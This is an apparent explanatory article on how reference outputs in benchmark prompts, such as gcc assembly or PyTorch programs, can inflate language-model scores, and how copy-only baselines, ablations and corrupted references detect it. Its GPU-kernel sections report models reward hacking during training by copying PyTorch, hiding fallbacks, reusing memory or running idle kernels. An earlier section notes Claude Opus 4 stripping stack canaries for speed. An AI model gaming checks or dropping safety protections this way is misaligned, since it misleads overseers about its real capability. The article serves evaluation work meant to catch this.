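# Reference outputs in evaluation prompts: whether they inflate measured language-model performance, and how to detect it

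## What a reference in the prompt is, and how it can raise a score

A benchmark tests a language model on a fixed set of tasks, each with a fixed way of scoring the answer. Many benchmarks also include in the prompt an output that already does all or part of the task, such as a compiler's version of a program, a machine's first draft of a translation, a hint taken from the official fix for a bug, or the correct answer among four options. A *reference* is any such output, or material derived from one, that can be read by the model under test or by a second model that grades the answers. A model with a reference in its prompt can earn its score by copying the reference instead of doing the task.

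*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts of this kind. Each one shows a C program and the assembly code (low-level instructions that a processor runs almost directly) that the compiler gcc made from it at its highest optimization level, then asks for faster assembly. In one case study, the program counts the ones in a number's binary form. gcc's version loops over the number one bit at a time. Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with a single processor instruction, popcnt, that counts all the ones at once. Another model could have returned gcc's loop unchanged. That answer would pass every test, because the loop is correct, and it would run at the same speed as the original.

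Most answers mix solving and copying. A model may keep gcc's labels, register choices and function calls, and change six lines in the middle. Whether the model should get credit for a working program because of those six lines depends on what the test is meant to measure.

### Who can read the reference

In the assembly prompt, the tested model reads the reference and can copy it. Other benchmarks show the reference only to a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The tested model then can't copy the reference, but the judge may raise an answer's score for resembling it, or lower a correct answer's score because the reference contains a mistake.

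Some expected outputs reach neither model. Wei and colleagues store the correct result for every test input, and a scoring program compares each generated program's results with them. No language model sees those results, so they fall outside the definition, whatever other faults they may have. (Translation researchers use the word differently. For them a "reference" is usually a human translation that only the scoring program reads.)

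### Specification, head start, replacement

A reference can raise a score by clarifying what the benchmark requires. Suppose hidden tests call a function named parse_date, but the task description never mentions that name. A programmer who writes a correct function under another name fails every test. A reference that contains the name corrects this flaw in the benchmark, and the resulting gain in score is deserved. The name is *specification information*, which is information a solver needs before the task is well defined.

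*Solution information* is what the reference reveals about how to do the work the test is meant to measure. Sometimes it leaves the model with a smaller problem. If the reference is a draft translation with the right terminology but clumsy syntax, the model only has to polish it. If the reference is gcc's assembly, the model starts with a correct program in which the compiler has already chosen where to store every value. In other cases, the model skips the work and returns the reference, verbatim or reworded.

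One passage of text can carry both kinds of information, so cutting a reference out of a prompt can remove both. A function's first line gives its name, which the tests need, but also the type of each argument, which reveals part of the design. In the assembly prompt, the C source already fixes what the program must do, so nearly everything in the reference is solution information. The exception is which of the two common notations for x86-64 assembly to use, which the reference shows and the rest of the prompt does not specify.

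### The same score under two claims

*Inflation* is the part of a score that is due to the reference but that someone credits to the model. The amount of inflation therefore depends on what they claim the score shows about the model.

The same answers and scores can support one claim about a model much better than another. When the prompt includes gcc's compiled version of a program, a high correctness score gives almost no support to the claim that the model can compile C, because a correct answer may come entirely from gcc. A speedup over gcc's code does support the claim that the model can improve compiled code, because that claim takes the compiled code as given and the speedup is the model's own contribution. Wei and colleagues made the same distinction after a trial without the assembly, concluding that models can build on compiler output but cannot replace compilers.

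Educational testing has long had an account of validity in which no test is valid or invalid in itself. Reynolds (2026) applies this account to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writing that validity "belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of scores". One benchmark result may be good evidence that a model will succeed on similar items but poor evidence that it will succeed in open-ended professional work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure in which evaluators write down the intended inference and the conditions under which it would hold, then narrow the inference to what the evidence on those conditions supports. When a prompt contains a reference, those conditions should always include that the model, not the reference, produced what the claim is about.

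Jarmak (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. She argues that a passing score supports a claim of capability only if the benchmark matches the intended workload, the grader rejects wrong work, and the solution is independent of anything the model saw earlier or during the task. Taken literally, the last condition would disqualify every test of editing, since an editor has to see the text. It works better if "solution" means the part of the output credited to the model, which is the whole program for the compiling claim and only the changes for the improving claim.

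Which score is right also depends on how the model will be used. A company that plans to run a model on its compiler's output will always have the reference, so the score with the reference is the right one for its purposes.

### Why language models copy from their prompts

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, over an enormous quantity of text. Names and quotations often recur within a text, as do variables in code. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that roughly 60 percent of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear earlier in the same stretch of up to about 4,000 tokens. Many of those are commas and "the", so the figure overstates how much of the text a model could predict by copying alone. Still, recognizing and continuing repeated passages improves a model's predictions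 on almost every document, so training favors this ability.

The best-understood machinery for doing this is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic after finding it in very small models. Attention heads are the components through which a transformer, the usual design of a language model, moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that depends on a partner in an earlier layer. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair works like this:

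1. The earlier head writes into each position a trace of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now also carries "cat".
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to positions whose trace matches the current token. The position of "sat" matches.
3. The induction head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.
4. Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", then "mat".

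The circuit needs two layers because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the earlier head has run, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. So in the assembly prompt, once a model has written the first two instructions of gcc's loop, this circuit makes it more likely to write the third.

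The main way to measure how much of a model's copying these heads explain is *ablation*, which means removing or altering one part and keeping the rest fixed. Taking the reference out of a prompt is also an ablation. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Later experiments have filled some of that gap. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while a model with 3 billion did badly but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but the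 MLP block, the other main component of the same layer, was at least as important for copying as the single strongest head.

Models also use attention heads other than induction heads to learn from their prompts. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Success depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compressed encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads intact did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. So a model probably uses different mechanisms to pick up the form of a good answer from a reference than to repeat the reference's lines.

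A model can also copy the content of a reference in different words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that alongside the attention heads that copy token by token, a second set copies whole words and names by meaning. When they disabled 32 of the token-level heads in Llama-3-8b and asked it to copy a short Python loop, the model produced a compact one-line expression with the same content. An intact model would have copied the loop verbatim, so the experiment shows that models are able to reword what they copy, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. A benchmark builder who looks for copying by comparing strings would miss such an answer.

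These studies examined the internal workings of small models, but the evidence for the largest models is behavioural. In July 2026 Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long, highly repetitive strings exactly. The models often failed, and on the longer strings they failed more than half the time. Accuracy was lower when more of the repeats were left intact. This suggests that large models copy in much the same way as small ones, because a system that finds its place by matching the last few tokens would make mistakes where several places match. Ordinary programs and translations contain far less repetition, so the result gives no reason to think that large models have trouble copying a normal reference.

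A model that already knows the answer can still copy a false one from the prompt. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) selected questions that small models answered correctly from memory but got wrong when the prompt stated a false answer as fact. The instructions also told the models to copy an answer from the context if it contained one. By adding a vector to the models' internal activations, the researchers could push them towards using memory or copying from the context. The push towards copying needed a tenth of the strength of the push towards memory and worked at more places in the input. The push towards memory worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and it made the text less fluent.

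Copying can be a legitimate part of a task, as when a model writing code has to quote a variable name correctly. When Godey and Artzi built a dedicated copying component into models with 1.7 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them, average scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points, though they attribute most of the benefit to a better flow of the training signal. Copying is a problem only because a benchmark may count it as evidence of a different ability.

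### The copy-only score

An easy way to measure the score a benchmark gives for copying the reference unchanged is to write a script that does only that and score its output. The result is the *copy-only score*.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a prompt that contains a working program and asks for a faster one. The benchmark reports the share of answers that pass the tests and the average speed relative to the original. A wrong or slower answer counts as 1.00 times the original's speed. Wei and colleagues use the same rule, on the grounds that the user can always keep the original.

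| What answers the tasks | Correct | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Script that returns its input | 100% | 1.00× |
| Model A: copies 80 programs, makes 20 twice as fast | 100% | 1.20× |
| Model B: rewrites all 100, makes 40 twice as fast, breaks 60 | 40% | 1.40× |

The script has no skill but gets full marks for correctness, so a high correctness score is not evidence of skill on this benchmark. Ranking models by correctness also puts them close to upside down, with model B last even though it has the most successful rewrites. Speed is more informative because copying earns exactly 1.00, so a higher score has to come from a change to the program unless it is noise in the timing. That change may be evidence of skill, but the original may also have been so badly written that any rewrite would beat it, or the model may have deleted a safety check that the tests never exercise.

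Researchers who work on editing have seen this problem for years, mostly with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an output shares with the expected text. *Learning to Update Natural Language Comments Based on Code Changes* (2020) includes a baseline that leaves the outdated comment unchanged. It scored 46.2 on BLEU-4, and baselines that usually made no edit beat the paper's own model on that measure. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), returning the faulty program scored 90.80, compared with 88.67 for a trained model, even though it repaired nothing. In *Excision Score* (2025), Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues propose that a system that echoes its input should score badly, for instance zero. Their measure deletes whatever the original, the expected revision and the answer have in common, then compares the rest. This fixes the problem for similarity measures,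 but not for correctness tests whose reference is already correct. For those tests, the remedy is to publish the score from copying alone next to the model's.

A script should produce the copy-only score, not a model told to copy. Wen and colleagues' experiments show that a model can make mistakes even when it is only trying to copy, so a result below the copy-only score does not by itself mean that the model tried to do more than copy.

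### Why the reference gap is not the inflation

The obvious next step is to run the benchmark again without the reference. The *reference gap* is the difference, for the same model on the same tasks:

reference gap = score with the reference − score without it

Suppose model A, given only a description of each program, writes 70 working programs out of 100, and its gap in correctness is 30 points. For the claim "model A can write working programs from a description", all 30 points may be inflation. But if 10 of the 30 failures occurred because the tests call a function by a name that only the original program contained, those 10 points are due to specification information, and the inflation is 20 points. For the claim "model A can speed up a working program", the gap in correctness is irrelevant.

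The gap is also a net figure. If a reference supplies the answer on 35 tasks but misleads the model on 5 it would otherwise have solved, the gap is 30. A gap of zero does not rule out copying either, because a model that could write all 100 programs unaided might still copy them all when given a reference. The claim that it can write them would be true, but the evidence would come from the run without the reference.

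One improvement is to swap the reference instead of removing it. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026), a study of models that generate video of a given subject, compares scores under an "oracle" reference, which the model can reuse directly, with scores under a "canonical" one. It calls the difference the copying gain. Because the model has a reference in both conditions, much of the difficulty they share cancels out. Models that scored higher on the conventional test also had larger copying gains, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the paper warns that copying does not necessarily explain every high score under the oracle reference.

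An experimenter can detect copying in the output by planting a known error in the reference, which makes it a *corrupted reference*. The *adoption rate* is the share of outputs that reproduce the planted error, minus the share that contain it when the prompt has no reference. If 35 of 100 answers contain the error with the corrupted reference and 5 of 100 contain it without a reference, the adoption rate is 30 percentage points. Interpretability researchers use the same logic inside the network. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) changes the name that certain attention heads read at its first mention and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If the output of those heads follows the new name, they are carrying that name and not just registering that some name occurs twice. A planted error is also likely to survive a paraphrase, so it can reveal copying that a string comparison would probably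 miss. But it detects copying only at the place where it was planted, so a model that corrects the error and copies every other line will have an adoption rate near zero.

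## Compiler output in the prompt: rewriting assembly code

In a paper first posted in May 2025, Wei and colleagues studied whether language models can act as superoptimizers, which turn a program into a faster one, ideally the fastest possible, that still does the same thing. Earlier test sets for this problem held fragments of 2 to 15 lines with no loops. Wei and colleagues built theirs from 8,072 whole programs, averaging 130 lines of assembly, from CodeNet, a large collection of answers to programming-contest problems. They kept 200 programs for evaluation and used the other 7,872 to train their own model, SuperCoder.

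Each prompt contains assembly that gcc produced at its -O3 setting. Each program has about nine tests, which the model never sees. Together they run 96.2% of the program's lines and 87.3% of its branches on average, and a rewrite fails if any output is wrong. The researchers time each program with hyperfine, discarding the first three runs and averaging the next ten. On the evaluation programs, gcc's own optimizations give a 2.65-fold speedup over unoptimized code, so the model starts from code that is already fairly fast.

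### Correct answers and faster answers

Wei and colleagues tested 23 existing models. The table shows six of them, along with SuperCoder and the copy-only score. The last column is calculated from the published averages. A failed answer counts as 1.00×, so dividing the average gain by the share of answers that passed gives the average gain among passing answers.

| What answers the tasks | Compiles | Passes all tests | Average speed | Median speed | Average speed if passing |
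|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that returns gcc's assembly | 100% | 100% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 5.0% | 1.02× | 1.00× | about 1.4× |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 1.13× | 1.00× | about 3.2× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5% | 58.5% | 1.22× | 1.10× | 1.38× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.0% | 51.5% | 1.43× | 1.58× | 1.83× |
| LLM Compiler 13B | 60.5% | 59.5% | 1.34× | 1.27× | 1.57× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.9% | 61.4% | 1.10× | 1.00× | 1.16× |
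| SuperCoder | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.46× | 1.35× | 1.48× |

Every model, including SuperCoder, was correct less often than the script. Among the 23 existing models, the small Qwen model had the highest pass rate and Claude Opus 4 had the highest average speed.

Wei and colleagues report no rate of copying, but their median speedup implies that almost none of Claude Opus 4's correct answers can have been unchanged copies of gcc's output. Claude passed on 103 of the 200 programs, and its median speedup over all 200 was 1.58×. The 97 failures all count as 1.00×, so the median can only be that high if about 100 of the 103 passing programs ran at least 1.58 times as fast as gcc's.

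Qwen's figures look very different. Its 75th percentile is 1.00×, which means that at most a quarter of its answers were measurably faster than gcc's code. Yet 61.4% passed. At least 36% of its answers were therefore correct without being any faster, which is what copying would produce. (Harmless rewriting would produce it too, and only a comparison of the texts could tell the two apart.)

SuperCoder was trained from this same Qwen model. Its 25th percentile speedup is 1.17×, so roughly three quarters of its programs run at least 1.17 times as fast as gcc's. The remaining quarter includes the 5% of answers that failed, so unchanged copies can make up at most about a fifth of the total, if timing noise is small. This is good evidence that training did more than teach the model to repeat its prompt.

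GPT-4o did badly even though the prompt included a correct answer from gcc. Most of its programs compiled, but they left out directives and stack set-up, or called scanf without preparing its arguments. GPT-5 passed on only 12 programs but made those about three times as fast on average, which suggests that it rewrote the code heavily and usually broke something. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero because it filled its whole output with analysis and never wrote the code. So a low score in this test doesn't show that a model couldn't use the reference if it stayed closer to it.

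Worked examples in the prompt lowered both models' pass rates. When Wei and colleagues included two, Claude Opus 4's pass rate dropped from 51.5% to 15.0%, even though slightly more of its answers compiled. With four, it was 12.5%. By the same calculation as in the table, Claude's passing programs were about as fast as before (1.87×). Qwen's pass rate fell from 61.4% to 35.0% while its average speed stayed at 1.10×, so the average speedup among its passing programs rose. The examples may have led both models to depart further from gcc's text, which would mean that part of their original pass rates came from staying close to it. Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

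### What the speedups consist of

Wei and colleagues classified the changes that Claude Opus 4 made when it had eight attempts at each program. It restructured loops in 68.2% of cases and changed the arithmetic in 45.0%. In roughly a quarter, it removed the stack canary, a value that gcc places in memory so the program can detect a buffer overrun and stop. It also replaced checked versions of library functions with unchecked ones.

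Removing a canary can save time, and no test here would detect the removal. But a programmer could save the same time by turning the protection off in gcc. Wei and colleagues say they cannot automatically determine which changes caused which gains, so the share that comes from lost safety checks is unknown. Timing the answers against gcc's output with the same protections off would remove this doubt.

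Claude Opus 4's result depends heavily on the choice of programs. The main 200 come from a dataset that favours programs on which gcc's optimizations help a lot. On 200 programs drawn at random from CodeNet, Claude passed 43.0% and its average speedup was 1.10×, down from 1.43× on the main set. SuperCoder passed 93.5% and averaged 1.57×, slightly better than before. Wei and colleagues consider their conclusions largely unchanged. That seems right for SuperCoder, but Claude's 1.43× seems specific to the main set.

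*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from a similar set-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote assembly for 100 C programs from CodeNet, with test feedback and dozens of attempts at each. The rewritten code ran at 1.03 times the speed of code from clang, another widely used compiler, at its -O3 setting, and the 99th percentile was 1.16×. In Wei and colleagues' test, the same model averaged 1.22× with one attempt.

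Several differences could account for this. Mikek and colleagues used a different compiler and different hardware, timed the programs on inputs of widely varying size, and took a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very large speedups. They warn against comparing the exact figures. When the same model rewrote the C source and left the assembly to clang, the speedup was 1.18×, so most of the improvement it could make to these programs came from changing the source rather than the assembly.

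### Taking the assembly away

Wei and colleagues also tried prompts with only the C source. SuperCoder then produced no code that compiled, and other models degraded similarly. Summarizing this outcome, Mikek and colleagues say that the best model without extra training almost always fails.

SuperCoder's reference gap in correctness is thus 95 points, its entire pass rate, so the 95.0% is no evidence that it can compile C.

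SuperCoder's complete collapse is harder to explain. Its training prompts always included the assembly, so the prompt without it was unfamiliar as well as less informative. A model can fail on an unfamiliar prompt for reasons mostly unrelated to the missing content, such as answering in the wrong format.

The training may also have made the model dependent on gcc's text. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded answers more likely. An answer that failed any test received no reward, and a correct one received more the faster it ran. If the reward is proportional to speed, a rewrite that makes a program 1.5 times as fast has a higher expected reward than an unchanged copy only if it is correct more than two thirds of the time. Such a reward favors keeping gcc's code wherever a change is risky, and a model that keeps it gets no practice at writing those parts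 itself.

A third possibility is that a model this small could not write assembly from C even before training. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models short C routines without any assembly, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama never produced a program that would run. SuperCoder is slightly smaller, with 7 billion parameters. If its parent model also scores zero without the assembly, then training did not remove an ability to write assembly from C. Separating these explanations would require training one model on prompts that include the assembly and another on prompts that don't, then testing each model on both kinds of prompt.

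Nobody had trained the other models in the trial on Wei and colleagues' prompt, so their decline can't come from a mismatch between training and test on this benchmark. It more likely reflects how little assembly code is in models' training data. According to Mikek and colleagues, assembly makes up 0.08% of The Stack, a popular training dataset of code, while C and C++ make up 13%.

### How much speed timing noise can add

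Because every slower program counts as 1.00×, random errors in timing can raise the average but never lower it below 1.00×.

Suppose a model returns gcc's assembly unchanged, and that the measured speed varies around 1.00 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. Half of the measurements fall below 1.00 and count as exactly 1.00. The other half lie above it, by 0.80 standard deviations on average. Averaged over both halves, the excess is 0.40 standard deviations (0.399, more precisely):

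expected score = 1 + 0.399 × 0.05 ≈ 1.02

So a copy would appear 2% faster than the original. This figure depends on an assumed level of noise, and most of the published speedups are far too large for the effect to explain. Only passing programs can benefit, so for Qwen, with 61.4% passing, the effect would account for about 0.01 of its 0.10 gain. For Claude Opus 4 it would be smaller, because nearly all of its passing programs were so far above 1.00× that the rule never applied to them.

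Choosing the fastest of several attempts adds to the effect. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With 5% noise, eight identical copies would score about 1.07× if the same timings were used to choose the fastest copy and to score it. SuperCoder's speedup rose from 1.46× to 1.93× with eight attempts, so noise of this size could explain only a small part of the increase.

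Real timing noise can be much worse than 5%. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 programs against themselves with hyperfine, the tool that Wei and colleagues use. The average "speedup" was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs reached 1.91×. Counting the slower half as 1.00× would have raised the average further.

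Wei and colleagues probably had less noise than that, since they discard warm-up runs and average over ten runs on each of several inputs. Qwen's results also suggest less noise. If all its passing answers had been copies and the noise had been as large as in Shypula and colleagues' trial, its 75th percentile would have been about 1.08×, but the published figure is 1.00×. Still, timing gcc's assembly against itself on the same machine would settle the question and take little effort.

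Shypula and colleagues dealt with the problem by timing programs on a simulated processor, which gives the same result every time. They asked models to speed up C++ programs included in the prompt, so copying was possible there too. Even without timing noise, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ranked in opposite orders on correctness and speed. With a plain instruction and one attempt, GPT-4 gave a correct program 93.25% of the time, but only 8.49% of its answers were both correct and at least 10% faster. GPT-3.5 was correct less often (80.67%) but met both conditions nearly twice as often (16.26%).

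On real hardware, a stricter speedup threshold helps prevent unchanged copies from counting as improvements. *SeGaBench*, the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026), accepts a problem only if its known solution is at least 1.05 times as fast as the best compiled version. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must also be above 1.0 in two separate measurement sessions. Evaluators could apply the same rule to models' answers.

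### Models as compilers

Other researchers have tested models on writing assembly without a finished version in the prompt. Their results help show what gcc's assembly contributed.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues built CompilerEval, a benchmark of 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. The model writes the assembly for each routine, and a template supplies the rest of the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models in the main comparison, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts on x86 processors, 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V. ARM and RISC-V have simpler instructions, which may explain the higher success rates.

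The researchers recorded about 18,400 errors across the four models, and some 88% of them stopped the program from being built. The models used instructions that don't exist in that form, registers that don't fit and symbols they had already defined. Only 622 errors were programs that ran and gave a wrong result. In Wei and colleagues' test, where the prompt included gcc's assembly, GPT-4o had the opposite problem, as four in five of its answers compiled but only one in twenty passed. The programs differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the idea that a reference helps a model most with the form of assembly, and less with keeping the program correct once the model starts to change it.

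*QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from LLVM IR, the intermediate form that clang produces before assembly. Its prompts therefore contain compiler output too. Clang has already parsed the C and worked out the types, so the model only has to do the last stage of compilation. On 151 programs with difficult loops, with up to two rounds of debugging, GPT-4o got 3 right, o1 got 30 and DeepSeek-R1 got 69 (45.70%). Of DeepSeek-R1's correct programs, 33 ran faster than clang's -O3 code.

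DeepSeek-R1 thus produced no programs that compiled in Wei and colleagues' test, where the prompt included the answer, but got nearly half correct in a test without it. The chance to debug and the room for a long answer probably matter more here than the reference. Comparisons between benchmarks can't isolate the effect of a reference, so an ablation on the same tasks is useful.

Fang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 review records of its own debugging and write rules for future attempts. The rules cover, for example, which section of the file holds the code, how to mark a call to an outside function, and which register to clear before returning. With these rules in the prompt, the model solved 16 of 25 held-out programs, up from 11, and 32 of 40 on a simpler set, up from 20.

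None of these rules reveals the solution to a particular program. gcc's assembly demonstrates many of the same conventions, so when Wei and colleagues removed it, they removed information about the conventions along with the answer. Whether that information should count as part of the specification depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can compile C, the conventions are part of the skill, because a compiler has to know them, but if the claim is that it can devise efficient code, they are closer to the name of the function that the tests call. Putting gcc's assembly for an unrelated program in the prompt would keep most of the conventions and remove the solution.

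Models that specialize in compiling, or that work in small steps, have done far better than the C-only trial would suggest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to translate C into x86 assembly, and its output behaved correctly more than 91% of the time. *LEGO-Compiler* (2025) splits a program into blocks, has a model translate them step by step, and joins the results. It reports over 99% accuracy on ExeBench, a collection of C functions, and 97.9% on AnsiBench. However, ExeBench contains many very short programs. Fang and colleagues took 200 of the longest from its test set, cleaned them up and supplied them as LLVM IR. DeepSeek-R1 got 54.5% of these right with an ordinary prompt.

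Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 studies in *The New Compiler Stack*. They name correctness and scaling to large programs as the main obstacles, and consider systems that combine models with ordinary compilers the most promising. Models can also write a compiler instead of translating each program directly. In early 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of about $20,000. Writing a compiler is a different task from translating one program in a single answer, and the agents had many chances to correct their work. But a system that can do this no longer needs gcc's assembly for a program in order to produce its own. Wei and colleagues' verdict that models cannot replace compilers was limited to models "in their current state", meaning those of 2025.

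## A working program in the prompt: GPU kernels

Wei and colleagues could remove gcc's assembly from their prompts because the C source still specified what each program had to do. This is rarely possible in tests of GPU kernels. A *GPU kernel* is a function that a graphics processor (GPU) runs on many threads at once, for example to multiply two matrices or apply one formula to every number in an array. Neural networks consist mostly of such operations, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run.

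The usual test is *KernelBench* (2025), which has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole neural networks. Each prompt contains a program written with PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and the model must write a faster version using its own kernels. Models usually write these in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. The benchmark runs both programs on the same random inputs, compares the outputs and times them. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of problems on which the model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch program. In early 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems on average.

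The PyTorch program is both the specification and a correct answer. In a problem on layer normalization, a standard step in neural networks, one line does the whole computation by calling PyTorch's built-in version. A model can keep that line and rename the class from Model to ModelNew, as the format requires. The copy-only score is therefore 100% for correctness and about 1.00× for speed.

Since 1.00× is also the threshold for fast_1, timing noise can make a copy count as a success. Suppose a model returns five copies of a program and the evaluator keeps the fastest. The original and the five copies are all equally likely to get the best time, so the fastest copy beats the original five times in six. Averaging over more runs would shrink the margin without changing that probability, so the remedy is again a stricter threshold, such as 1.2×.

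### Taking the program away

Without the PyTorch program, a model would not know which operations to perform, in what order or with what constants. It would fail because the task was unspecified, so the reference gap would be a poor measure of copying.

An evaluator could describe the task in words instead. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31 tasks taken from real changes to PyTorch and two other AI frameworks. Five models succeeded in 15 of 65 attempts (23.08%) when the task was to speed up an existing Triton kernel, but in only 3 of 55 (5.455%) when no Triton version existed. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference is not a reference gap, and writing a new kernel may simply be harder. Some of the successes could also be copies of the existing kernel. An answer only had to keep the whole system at least 98% as fast as the official change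 did, and an unchanged kernel could do that wherever the official change had gained less than 2%.

For KernelBench itself, an evaluator has to look for copying in the output by checking whether the model's kernels or PyTorch's did the computation. Comparing the output's text with the reference is of limited use, because a faithful translation into CUDA should perform the same operations as the original, and because one copied call can perform all the computation inside a page of new code.

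### Why training can reinforce copying

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench problems to train a model to write CUDA kernels. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the PyTorch program from the prompt. Some answers copied the program directly. Others put a broken CUDA kernel inside an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, or defined a new class that inherited its computation from the original.

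A correct answer earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to PyTorch, and a wrong one earned nothing. A copy of the PyTorch program in the prompt therefore earned 1.3 points, while a genuine, correct kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed earned only 0.8.

The training method compares answers to the same problem. The model writes 16 answers, and each gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

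advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 15 honest attempts fail and receive a reward of 0, while one answer copies PyTorch and receives 1.3. The mean reward is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy has an advantage of about 3.9 and each honest attempt about −0.26. Training then makes copying more likely and honest attempts less likely. Lowering the reward for copies would not help. If it were 0.1 instead of 1.3, the mean and standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the copy's advantage would still be about 3.9.

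If four of the 15 honest attempts run twice as fast as PyTorch, each earns 2.3 points. Their advantage is then about 1.6, and the copy's falls to about 0.6.

Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, an error handler or the Python keyword "pass", which the inheriting answers used. This stops training from reinforcing the copies it catches. But if the other 15 answers to the same problem also fail, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can improve a model's kernels only if some of them already work, so the researchers switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B.

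On chains of operations, QwQ-32B still wrote kernels for quick steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and used PyTorch for the convolution, the step most worth speeding up. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

With these checks in place, training raised the share of problems solved from 56% to 82% and average speed from 0.53× to 1.10×, counting the best of 16 attempts with eight rounds of revision each. Copying could explain the improvement only if it had escaped the checks. In one case, Kevin wrote its own three-dimensional convolution and combined it with the three steps that followed. The first version ran at 1.06× and the seventh at 1.93×.

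The researchers also found that an answer could reuse PyTorch's output without containing any of its code. KernelBench ran the PyTorch program first, and the tested kernel could then receive the same memory, with the correct result still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. Running the tested kernel first fixed this.

### Six ways to get credit for an idle kernel

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. They describe six tricks they observed. The last three columns of the table follow from their descriptions, assuming the answer contains no other kernel.

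| What the answer does | Does its code lead to a kernel? | Does a kernel run? | Does a kernel do the main work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls PyTorch's own operator | No | No | No |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | No | No | No |
| Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Yes | No | No |
| Uses PyTorch's operator, then a kernel that copies the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses a kernel only to add zeros or multiply by ones | Yes | Yes | No |
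| Runs a kernel and discards its result | Yes | Yes | No |

Tehrani and colleagues' automatic check covers only the first of these questions. It starts at the answer's entry point, follows every name in the code and rejects the answer if it finds no kernel. Four of the six tricks would pass this check, so the researchers relied on GPT-5 itself to catch them, giving it each answer along with a list of known tricks.

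After training, GPT-5's first attempts were correct 77.0% of the time, up from 43.7%. Reuse that escaped both checks could account for part of this gain. The share of problems on which it beat TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, also rose from 14.8% to 21.8%, which is better evidence of skill. TorchInductor already combines operations to save time, so an unchanged copy of an ordinary PyTorch program would seldom beat it by much.

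### Finding out which code did the work

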